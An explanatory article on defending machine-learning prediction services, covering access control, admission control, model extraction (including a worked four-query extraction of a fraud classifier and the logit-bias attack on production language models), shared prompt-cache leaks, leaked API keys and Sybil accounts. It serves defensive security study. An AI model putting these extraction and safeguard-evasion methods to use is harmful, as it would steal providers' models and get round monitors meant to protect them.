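# Access control and admission control for machine-learning prediction services

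## Prediction services, their users and the attacks on them

A prediction service lets outsiders use a machine-learning model over a network without holding a copy of it. The user sends an input, and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns the output. A query is a request for the model's output on one input. Programs send queries through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies.

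A prediction service lets a provider sell predictions while keeping the model private. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out a tension in this in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, since almost anyone may send queries but the model and its training data are often confidential. Some users want to trick the model or copy it. Providers can defend against them with access control, which depends on who is asking, and admission control, which depends on what the query and its answer contain.

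### What goes in and what comes out

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It returns a label, often with a confidence score that expresses how strongly the model favours that label. The payments company Stripe runs a fraud classifier called Radar. A shop sends it the details of a card payment and learns how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the shop receives a risk label (normal, elevated or highest) and, on certain price plans, a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk. In Stripe's sample responses, a payment with a score of 23 goes through, one with 68 is queued for manual review, and one with 92 is not sent to the card network. Stripe's *Radar risk signals for any payment processor* explains that a business can also submit a payment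 that another company processes and receive only the risk signals.

A language model behind an API takes a text, called the prompt, and returns a text that it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Stop reasons and fallback*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, shows a response containing the text, a count of the input and output tokens, and a "stop reason", a short code for why the text ended. Some services also return probabilities. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the logarithm of that probability for each token in the answer, along with up to five of the most likely alternatives. OpenAI's newer interface also lists log probabilities as an optional output, and it can return the model's reasoning, the working that the model writes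 before its answer, in encrypted form.

The provider chooses how much an answer contains, and this choice matters a good deal to an attacker. A fraudster who sees only "elevated" knows that the payment stayed below the top category, but with a score of 68 the fraudster would also know that it was seven points below.

### Who is asking, and what the query contains

The vocabulary of access control comes from work on shared computers. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting a principal access to certain information. They defined a principal as the entity in the system that holds such grants, and so the "unit of accountability". They called a principal that several people use a protection group.

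For a prediction service, it helps to distinguish accounts from principals. An account is the record in the provider's system to which queries and permissions are attached. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a query is made. One principal can hold many accounts, and many principals can share one. Authentication, strictly, means establishing which principal is behind a request. Checking an API key, the secret string that a program sends with each query, does not establish this, because a valid key proves only that the sender has the key. Authorisation determines what an authenticated principal may do, such as which models it may query and how often. Access control comprises authentication, authorisation and the machinery that enforces them. The classic example of such machinery is a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a resource, that nobody can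 bypass or alter, and that is small enough to verify.

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, argued that access control is hard to build for a model because services often authenticate weakly, as search engines do. Papernot proposed adding admission control, in which the service runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and decides whether the pair of input and output may leave it before anything reaches the user. In practice, providers also screen the input by itself. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has a similar step. According to Operator Framework's *Admission Webhook Reference*, its admission check comes after authentication and authorisation and before the system saves anything.

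A request can pass access control and still be declined. Suppose a developer with a paid account asks a Claude model to write out its internal reasoning word for word. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists the ways the request could fail access control, each with the three-digit code that a web server returns. The code is 401 for an expired or revoked key, 403 for a key without permission for the resource, and 429 for an organisation over its rate limit. This developer's key is valid, covers the model and has quota left, so the request passes. A safety classifier then checks separately whether the request breaks the provider's policies. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* puts requests for a model's internal reasoning in their own category, "reasoning_extraction". If the classifier declines the request before the model has produced anything, the developer gets code 200, which normally means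 success, with no content and the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic still charges for the query and counts it against the rate limit.

A developer whose request is rejected may have meant no harm. Anthropic says common causes include a prompt that asks for a scratchpad section before the answer, or for a "reasoning" field in structured output, and advises changing the prompt. The developer is still authorized to use the service under access control, and admission control rejects the request only because of its wording.

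### Adversarial probing

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a thief with stolen card numbers wants a fraudulent payment that the classifier scores as normal. Adversarial probing means sending a series of queries to find such an input or to learn how the model behaves.

Someone who has the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, can calculate which change to an input would move the output most. An outsider has to submit altered versions of an input and compare the answers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies these outsider attacks by what the service returns. In a score-based attack, the outsider sees confidence scores and can tell whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. In a decision-based attack, the service returns only the label, so the outsider learns something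 only where the label changes and has to search along that boundary. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is very little traffic for a large service, but a thousand variants of one payment would be unusual coming from a shop.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, tested deployed systems with millions of users and had full access to them. They found that attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt, even when they know every software component and the model's parameters.

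Monitoring queries will not catch every attack. An attacker can prepare adversarial examples on a different model and use them against the target, because models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes. NIST cites several papers describing attacks that did this without querying the target. Crude methods also work. In one case NIST reports, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using an optimisation method.

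### Model extraction

Model extraction means using a model's answers to queries to build a copy of the model or of some of its abilities. Tramèr and colleagues give three motives: the attacker may want to stop paying for queries, recover information about the training data, or prepare adversarial examples on a private copy without interference.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how answers add up to a model. It describes an input by $d$ numbers, $x$, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the sum into a confidence value:

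$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

The logarithm of $f(x)/(1-f(x))$ is exactly $w \cdot x + \beta$. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and the constant, so $d+1$ queries on random inputs determine them all with high probability. For a fraud model with 30 input features, that is 31 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues tested extraction on commercial services by attacking models they had trained in their own accounts. Extracting a logistic regression from Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Extracting a decision tree, a model that classifies by a chain of yes-or-no tests, from the service BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the original on every input tested. The decision tree attack would have cost between 40 cents and 20 dollars at BigML's lowest charge per query, depending on the subscription. When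 the service returned labels without confidence values, extraction still reached more than 99% agreement for a variety of models, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Language models have far too many parameters for an outsider to solve for all of them in this way, so the usual approach is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but distilling someone else's model without permission is extraction. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes copying a model's functionality from recovering its training data or hidden prompts. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, 2026) compares six extraction attacks on models that return only text. It measures success by the copy's capability and by its fidelity, meaning how closely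 it matches the original. A competitor would mostly care about capability, while someone preparing adversarial examples needs fidelity.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that extraction attacks on language models draw on sources as varied as random words, Wikipedia text and specialist questions, but all need to send many queries, each plausible by itself. A single query is weak evidence of an attack, and the evidence builds up over a window of traffic.

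### Distances, thresholds and error rates

To recognize related queries, a service needs a measure of how similar two queries are. Comparing them character by character works badly because a paraphrase changes nearly every character but little of the meaning. Many detectors therefore use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from inputs so that similar inputs get similar lists. If $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of two queries, the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between them is $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$. The variants that a prober sends tend to lie close together, while extraction queries are more likely to spread out because the attacker wants to cover everything the model can do.

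A detector turns such measurements into a score and compares it with a threshold, the value at which the service acts. Some decisions will be wrong at any threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate queries, accounts or time windows that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold usually raises both. Stripe likewise warns its customers that when they use fraud scores, blocking more transactions lets less fraud through but also stops more honest buyers.

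Even a low false positive rate can overwhelm a provider with false alarms. If a service receives a million queries a day and 100 of them belong to an attack, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 90 of the attacker's queries and 9,999 legitimate ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

### The path of a request

Providers arrange these checks in different ways, but a typical request goes through them in this order.

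1. The service checks identity. In most cases this means matching the key to an account. Whatever the provider knows about the principal it learned earlier, when the customer signed up or paid.

2. It checks permission and quota: whether this account may use this model, and whether it has queries left. Anthropic applies its rate limits to the whole organisation, so a second key does not bring a second allowance.

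3. It screens the input. The check may consider the query alone or set it against earlier queries that the service has stored, which is stateful detection.

4. The model runs. A fraud classifier produces its score in one step, while a language model may go on writing for some time.

5. The service screens the output. It can hold back a fraud score until the check is complete. A language model often streams its text to the user as it writes, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that step in partway through. By then the user has part of the answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard it, which an attacker need not do. The model may also decline by itself, in which case the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

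6. The service writes a log. Every response from Anthropic's API carries a unique request ID, by which staff can find the request again. Papernot adds that the provider must decide in advance what to record, and must protect the log from tampering, because attackers will go after it.

7. Analysts, or programs, later compare the logs of many accounts. They look for campaigns, which are coordinated series of queries with one purpose. The queries may come from Sybil accounts, many accounts that one principal controls while posing as many customers, or through a relay, an intermediary that forwards other people's queries through its own accounts. In 2018 Papernot considered it unclear how anyone could tell an attacker's reconnaissance from legitimate use.

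## The reference monitor applied to a model's query interface

The idea of a reference monitor dates from when many people shared one large computer. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to work on the same machine, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented a specialist panel's conclusions on how to make this safe. Most protection at the time kept outsiders away from the computer, but the panel worried more about malicious users who had legitimate access and tried to reach other people's data. Someone who attacks a prediction service is usually in the same position, with a valid, paid-up account.

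Anderson pictured permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or a program) and a column for each object (a file, a device or another program). Each cell lists what the subject may do to the object, such as read it or write to it. The reference monitor checks every attempted access against this table. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the checking mechanism, that it runs on every access, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system did not meet these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended the check whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have helped, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

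Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and two more from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. The list is still taught; Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, showed the original pages to a computer security class. The principles that matter most for a prediction service are complete mediation, least privilege, least common mechanism and compromise recording (one of the two from physical security). Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look but may still be fine.

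### Users, queries and predictions

Papernot mapped the reference monitor onto machine learning in 2018. In this mapping, users are the sources of requests, prediction queries are the requests, and the model or its prediction is the protected resource.

Much of the reference monitor concept fits a model's query interface well. The customer cannot tamper with the check because it runs on the provider's machines. Anderson considered a similar case, a system that only answers queries about a database. The panel thought that 1972 hardware could support a secure one, provided that the check covered every reference to the data and users could do nothing except send queries. The remaining risk was that a builder might hide a trap door in the software.

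The reference monitor is a worse fit for the queries a provider most wants to stop. Papernot wanted it to reject queries crafted to make the model err and queries that prepare for another attack, such as those used in model extraction. Anderson's table can specify who may query a model, but not whether they may do so in order to copy it. To identify such queries, the service has to judge their content, which usually takes another machine-learning model. That second model may be useful, but it is not small enough to analyse completely, so it does not meet Anderson's third requirement. Papernot explains that ordinary software testing helps little here. Nearly every prediction runs all the lines of a neural network's code, so testers learn almost nothing from measuring what share of the lines their tests have run.

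Content screening also fits poorly with fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. API keys follow this principle because the service rejects requests without one, but a filter that looks for harmful queries lets through whatever it fails to recognise. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that wrongly allowed access can go unnoticed in normal use, whereas a wrongly refused user complains. Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017), in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems*, found the principle hard to apply to privacy techniques that give everyone the same access under all circumstances. Papernot suggested withholding low-confidence predictions, though an attacker can adapt to the threshold.

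### Complete mediation

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For a prediction service, this means checking queries on every route to the model, and a large provider has several routes.

One route to the model is the batch endpoint, where a customer submits many queries at once and collects the answers later. Tramèr and colleagues found that the services they reviewed in 2016 accepted batches. The queries needed to copy a logistic regression do not depend on one another's answers, so an attacker can put them all in one batch. If the service makes one decision per batch, a single approval permits the whole extraction.

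Embedding endpoints return lists of numbers instead of text. Fine-tuning endpoints let customers train the provider's model further on their own examples and then query the result. The fine-tuned model keeps much of what the original could do, but it is a new object, so the provider has to attach the original's checks to it.

Cloud companies also resell access to other companies' models, and the reseller's serving system can differ from the developer's. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) timed the responses of 17 providers in September and October 2024. They found that Anthropic's own API stored and reused work on earlier prompts to Claude 3 Haiku, but they detected no such reuse when they queried the same model through Amazon. They saw the same difference between OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure for GPT-4o mini. This difference may be harmless,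 but it suggests that a provider cannot assume a check on its own API also runs on the reseller's.

Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any design that saves effort by storing the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. If a service stores the result of a key check for ten minutes, a thief can keep using a stolen key for up to ten minutes after its owner cancels it. Similarly, if the service checks an account only when a batch is submitted, a batch that waits in a queue overnight may run after the account has lost its permission.

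Complete mediation ends once an attacker has a copy of the model. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from the model's answers, but it needed about 20,600 queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a close copy of the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. The reconstruction ran on the attacker's own computer, where no monitor at the service could detect it.

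### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, every user and program has only the permissions its job requires. For a prediction service, this mostly means limiting which fields an answer contains and which settings a customer may change. For example, a shop that only wants to know whether to accept a payment does not need a score with six decimal places.

The best-known case concerns two settings that looked harmless. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of language models that OpenAI was selling access to. In such a model, the earlier layers turn a prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers, $g(p)$. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ and so produces a score, called a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

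$$z = W \cdot g(p)$$

The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the model's width $h$. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an $h$ between 4,096 and 8,192. Each list of scores contains $l$ numbers but lies in a space of $h$ dimensions. If an attacker collects more than $h$ complete lists, the extra ones are linear combinations of the others. Counting the independent lists gives $h$, and a standard matrix calculation then gives $W$, up to a linear transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

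No provider returned complete lists of scores. But some APIs returned log probabilities for the most likely tokens and let customers set a "logit bias", a number the service adds to the scores of chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. By using both features, Carlini and colleagues could work out the complete lists. OpenAI permitted the tests and confirmed the results. Recovering the final layer cost about $4 for the model ada and $12 for babbage. For one version of GPT-3.5, finding the width cost $200, and the researchers estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000. They did not recover that layer, and they saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer.

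According to a blog post by the same team, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited customers' ability to use log probabilities and logit bias in the same query. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues point out that logit bias has legitimate uses, such as constraining what a model writes. They estimate that access to both settings makes the attack about ten times cheaper, so the change raised the cost of the attack but did not rule it out.

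Least privilege typically makes extraction take more queries but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a two-class logistic regression from its confidence values. With labels alone, they needed 827 on average to get a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs. That is twenty times as many, but still a trivial amount of traffic. The inputs a service accepts also matter. BigML answered queries with some features left blank, which reduced the number of queries needed to copy one decision tree, trained on tax data, from 101,057 to 29,609.

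### Shared caches and the least common mechanism

Any mechanism that several users share can carry information from one to another, so Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum. A prediction service can hardly follow this advice fully, since its customers share the model. Queries do not change the model's parameters, so one customer's queries leave no trace there for another to find, but they can leave traces in a shared cache.

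Language-model providers use prompt caching to avoid repeating computation. Before a model answers, it computes intermediate values for every token in the prompt. If two prompts begin with the same words, the values for that beginning are the same, so the service can store them after the first prompt and reuse them to start the second answer sooner. If customers share the cache, a customer who gets an unusually quick answer can infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

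Gu and colleagues tested for prompt caching with two accounts. One account sent a prompt of random letters, and the other sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared the response times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 samples of each, and reported caching only when chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests. They found caching at eight of the 17 providers, seven of which shared the cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was among the seven only because of its embedding endpoint; its chat model shared the cache only within an organisation. They also inferred from the timings that each token's values in OpenAI's embedding model depend only on the preceding tokens, since this kind of reuse would not work otherwise. OpenAI had not made this part of the design public. After the researchers disclosed their results, at least five providers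 made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations.

Separation by organisation works only if each organisation is one customer. OpenRouter is a gateway that gives its users access to many providers through one API, and by default it forwards their queries under its own credentials. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. All three kept different accounts' caches apart when queried directly, but leaked between users when queried through OpenRouter. Groq reported cache hits in 100% of the tests between different users, and OpenAI in 4.8%. At Fireworks the evidence came from response times. The leak disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter.

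Fahey tested only one model per provider, with random prompts, and did not reconstruct anyone's real prompt. But the comparison isolates the cause. The providers' checks worked correctly on the identity the providers could see, which was OpenRouter's. Fahey proposes that gateways pass on an identifier for each user so that providers can keep each user's cache separate.

### Logs and compromise recording

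If a system cannot prevent a breach, it may at least record one reliably. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, which the next person to open it will notice. The owner can then react, for example by replacing a military plan that the enemy has seen. They thought the approach rare in computing because a break-in usually causes no physical damage, and a clever intruder can erase the other traces.

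Logs work reasonably well for detecting a stolen API key. Saltzer and Schroeder mention systems that record when each file was last used, which can alert the owner to unauthorised use. Similarly, a customer who sees thousands of queries on a Sunday when they expected few can infer that someone else is using their key.

Audit logs work less well when the model itself is at risk. The log of an extraction contains ordinary queries from a valid account and the answers that the service meant to give. Papernot wrote in 2018 that nobody knew whether a service could detect extraction, even under constraints on the attacker. As an alternative, Papernot discusses watermarking, in which the owner trains the model to respond unusually to certain secret inputs and can later recognise a stolen copy by the same responses. But the owner has to add the watermark before the theft, and removing a watermark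 is often easier than inserting one that lasts. Even discovering the theft quickly has limited value, since the provider can close the account but cannot recover the copy.

### Four permitted queries

The problems so far came from incomplete checks, such as a forgotten route or an extra field. Extraction can also succeed when every check works as designed, as a small fraud classifier with three features shows.

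Let $x_1$ be 1 if the card and the delivery address belong to different countries, and 0 otherwise. Let $x_2$ be 1 for a returning customer and 0 for a new one, and let $x_3$ be the number of failed payment attempts in the past hour. The model is a logistic regression, so the log-odds of its confidence $f$ that a payment is fraudulent are a weighted sum:

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + \beta$$

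An outsider who knows the features but none of the four parameters submits four payments.

| Payment | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Confidence returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer, same country | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0474 | −3.00 |
| New customer, different countries | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.00 |
| Returning customer, same country | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0180 | −4.00 |
| New customer, one failed attempt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0759 | −2.50 |

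In the top row all the features are zero, so $\beta = -3$. Each of the other rows adds one weight to $\beta$, which gives $w_1 = -1 - (-3) = 2$, $w_2 = -4 - (-3) = -1$ and $w_3 = -2.5 - (-3) = 0.5$. The outsider now has the whole model and can score any payment without querying the service. For example, a new customer with different countries and four failed attempts has log-odds of $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$ and a confidence of 0.73.

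None of the four queries is suspicious. An honest shop could easily send the same four payments in an afternoon and receive the same four answers. No single query can be identified as the harmful one either, because recovering all the parameters takes all four answers, in any order. Four people with one account each could also send one query apiece and pool the results.

Tramèr and colleagues did this with larger models on commercial services in 2016. They used only the public interfaces and did not try to get around authentication or access control.

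| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records (income) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The same algebra gives the number of queries for the handwritten-digit model. Each of its ten classes has a constant and a weight for each of the 64 features, which makes 650 unknowns and so 650 queries. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, they cost about seven cents. The time depended mostly on how fast the service replied, which was about a tenth of a second per query at Amazon and half a second at BigML.

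For neural networks, there is no exact number of queries at which the copy is complete. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters. Their copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs after 1,112 queries, about half the number of unknowns, and on 99.9% after 4,450. To stop an attacker before the copy became useful, a provider would have to decide what level of agreement makes a copy useful.

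### Permitted totals in statistical databases

Database designers faced this problem decades earlier. A statistical database answers queries about groups, such as the total salary of a department, and is supposed to keep individual records secret. An obvious rule is to refuse queries about very small groups.

Suppose a company's database refuses to give salary totals for fewer than five people. The company's legal department employs eleven men and one woman. The database will give the total for the department, $1,210,000, and the total for its men, $1,100,000. Subtracting one from the other gives the woman's salary, $110,000. In *The Tracker* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz used the name "trackers" for queries that pad a small group with other people to meet the minimum. They showed that trackers exist in most databases and are usually easy to find, so a minimum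 group size offers little protection.

Another obvious remedy is to add random errors to the answers. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed how large the errors need to be. They considered a database that holds one secret bit for each of $n$ people and reports how many people in a chosen group have a 1. If the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire database in a reasonable time, using not many more than $n$ questions. For 10,000 people, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so errors of two or three would not help.

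In a prediction service, the parameters correspond to the secret records and the confidence scores to the totals. Noise has the same drawback here. Carlini and colleagues note that adding enough noise to the scores would have prevented their attack, but could also make the model less useful to everyone else.

Database research eventually found a principled answer, differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the results. The methods that Abadi and colleagues review apply it to machine learning by adding noise during training, so the guarantee holds however many queries an attacker sends. It protects the people in the training data but not the model's secrecy, and the analysis assumes that the attacker can already inspect the model's internals. It is hard to see how a similar guarantee could cover the model itself. Answers can remain useful when any one person's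 record has almost no effect on them, but the model's parameters determine them completely.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider worked out which policies a reference monitor can enforce in principle. He considered mechanisms that monitor a system step by step, have information only about the steps taken so far, and can halt the system before a forbidden step. Such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if each run of the system can be judged without comparing it to other possible runs, and if any run that breaks the policy does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the breach. "No program sends a message after reading this file" meets both conditions, because the monitor can record that the program has read the file and then block the message.

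A reference monitor cannot enforce the policy "nobody obtains a copy of the model". In the four-query example, the outsider copies the model by doing a few subtractions on their own computer, outside the monitor's reach. Only the four payments and four answers pass through the monitor, and these would be identical if the customer were a shop that stored the answers and never used them again, so the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

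A stricter policy would require that the answers reveal nothing about the parameters. To judge whether a service complies, one has to compare its answers with those it would have given in runs with other parameters. Schneider excludes information-flow policies for this reason. A useful prediction service would violate the policy anyway, since its answers have to depend on its parameters.

A monitor can enforce a limit on exposure. For the fraud classifier, the policy could be that no principal receives confidences for four linearly independent queries, which together determine all the parameters. This policy satisfies Schneider's conditions, and the monitor can enforce it by refusing the fourth such query. However, it would also refuse honest shops, most of them on their first day. For a neural network, a copy improves gradually as exposure increases, so the provider would have to choose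 how good a copy to allow. Looser limits are still worth having because they raise the attacker's costs, but they do not enforce the policy the provider wanted.

Such a limit also requires the service to know who the principals are. If the service counts queries by account, a principal with four accounts gets four allowances. If it counts all customers together, it can answer only three informative queries in total before it has to shut down. Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem with limiting how often customers may use logit bias on the same prompt. The service would have to record everyone's queries and, to stop Sybil accounts, pool those records across customers, which creates privacy risks.

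### Weak authentication and the case for admission control

Anderson wrote that the reference monitor presupposes positive identification of all users at all times, but he left the means of identification outside the concept. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that complete mediation implies "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request". An Air Force computer centre could come close to meeting this requirement because it cleared its users in advance and controlled the terminals, but a company that sells predictions to anyone with a payment card cannot.

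Papernot argues for admission control on the grounds that where authentication is weak, the provider needs a check that works without knowing who is asking. Papernot adds that even a model that complies with every stated policy may misbehave in ways the people who wrote the policy did not foresee, much as a program can follow its specification and still contain a memory error that an attacker can exploit. Policies are also hard to specify. Differential privacy offers a precise definition of privacy, but Papernot knew of no equally precise way to state that a model should do its intended task and nothing else.

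The argument is convincing for adversarial examples. An altered input may look odd in itself or resemble nothing in the training data, and the service can detect this no matter who sent it. The argument is weaker for extraction, at least if admission control considers one query and its answer at a time. All four payments in the fraud example would pass such a check because there is nothing wrong with any of them. To catch the extraction, the service would have to look at the four together, which requires some reason to think they came from the same person.

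## Why an account says little about who is asking

To catch the four-payment extraction, a service would have to detect that the four queries belong together. Grouping queries by account works if every principal has one account that nobody else uses, but this is seldom true of a prediction service. People open accounts under false names, steal them, share them and rent them out, and some services answer people who have no account.

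### Services that answer strangers

A search engine would lose most of its users if they had to register before searching. A mail provider is even less able to require registration, because its spam filter has to classify mail from unknown senders. A spammer can probe the filter by opening a mailbox with the same provider, sending messages to it and seeing which ones land in the junk folder. Mail providers can check which internet domain a message came from, but a spammer can register a new domain for a few dollars.

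Stripe's fraud classifier answers only businesses that have an account, but a fraudster with stolen cards can probe it without one. Each time the fraudster attempts a purchase at an online shop, the shop sends the payment details to Stripe, and the fraudster learns something from whether the payment goes through. Stripe has correctly identified the shop but doesn't know who chose the input. Many products built on language models work the same way. If an airline's chatbot forwards passengers' questions to a model under the airline's key, the model's provider sees only the airline as its customer.

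### What an API key proves

Anyone who holds an API key can use it. A stricter check on each query would be awkward, because most keys are stored in software that runs unattended, with nobody to type a password or confirm a login on a phone.

A customer may sign up with only an email address and a payment card. These are enough for billing, but they do not show that two accounts belong to different people, or that the person who opened an account is the one now using it.

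### Leaked and stolen keys

Many keys are publicly visible on websites. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the landing pages of 9.3 million web domains, using a September 2025 crawl that had recorded everything a browser receives when it loads each page. A scanning program found about two million strings that looked like keys for 14 services. The researchers then tested each string on the service it seemed to belong to, using a harmless request such as asking which account the key is for. They found 1,748 working keys, including 181 for OpenAI that appeared on 256 websites.

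Most of the keys were in JavaScript, the code that a website sends to the visitor's browser. A developer who puts a key there instead of on the company's own server exposes it to everyone who opens the page. Demir and colleagues searched older crawls for the first 15 characters of each key and found that the keys had been visible for an average of 12 months. After they wrote to the owners, about half of the exposed keys disappeared within two weeks.

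The true number is certainly higher, because the study covered only landing pages and 14 services and counted only keys that still worked. The scanner found another 856 strings in OpenAI's format. Most were well-formed keys that had already been cancelled, and any of them may have worked for a while before that.

Published program code also leaks secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites the security company GitGuardian, whose detectors found 23.8 million passwords, keys and other secrets in code made public on GitHub during 2024, 25% more than the year before. This count is much larger than the one for websites, but it is weaker evidence because it covers secrets of every kind, depends on what the detectors recognise, and may include secrets that no longer work. Only 18% of the strings in OpenAI's format that Demir and colleagues tested worked.

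AI agents, programs in which a language model acts by itself, leak keys too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned the posts on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, posted by 101 agents. At least one was in Anthropic's format. The scan matched strings to a pattern, so some may be fake or expired keys.

Thieves can also steal keys from a service where many customers store them. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts models and applications, announced that someone had gained access to secrets its users had stored for their applications, and advised those affected to replace them. The intruder may not have taken or used every key.

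A stolen key is more useful to an attacker than a new account. It comes with the victim's payment history and quota, and the attacker's queries are mixed with the victim's ordinary ones. A detector that scores the account by its history starts from the victim's favourable record. If the provider closes the account, the victim loses the service and the attacker moves on to another key.

### Open model servers

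Companies and hobbyists who run a model on their own machines often don't set up authentication. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for such machines with FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected computers. They searched for 15 software packages by traits such as page title or port number. Their count on April 20, 2025 was 320,102 reachable services. Nearly half, 155,423, ran Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally that does not require a key by default.

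The total covers all services that anyone could reach, some of which may have required a password. It also includes about 29,000 general programming tools (Jupyter notebooks and FastAPI pages) that may not have a language model behind them. Hou and colleagues sent requests to a sample of each kind of service to test what a stranger could do. They report widespread access without authentication, including to critical operations. The interfaces they studied include commands for loading, listing and deleting models. Over 210,000 of the services had no valid domain name, which must make it hard to find out whom to warn.

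A server like this has a single row in Anderson's table of permissions, and that row covers everybody. The harm depends on the model. If the owner downloaded it from a public site, an attacker has no reason to extract it through queries, and the owner mainly loses computing time. The harm is greater if a company has trained the model further on its own records. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google's John Hultquist warned that smaller companies running their own models also face extraction, particularly if the training data included sensitive business information.

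### One principal with many accounts

An attacker can open new accounts instead of stealing existing ones. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analysed the general problem of one party using many identities and named it after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The paper deals with peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Storing a file on three computers doesn't protect it if they are really one machine under three names, because the machine's owner can destroy all the copies at once.

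In Douceur's model, a participant knows others only by the messages they send. One way to tell whether two identities are different parties is to rely on a trusted authority that certifies them. Without one, the participant can only test resources, for instance by giving every identity a puzzle that takes a computer a minute to solve. The test cannot be too hard, because the weakest honest participant must be able to pass it. Let $R_{\min}$ be the resources of that weakest participant and $R$ those of the attacker. The attacker can then present

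$$g = \left\lfloor \frac{R}{R_{\min}} \right\rfloor$$

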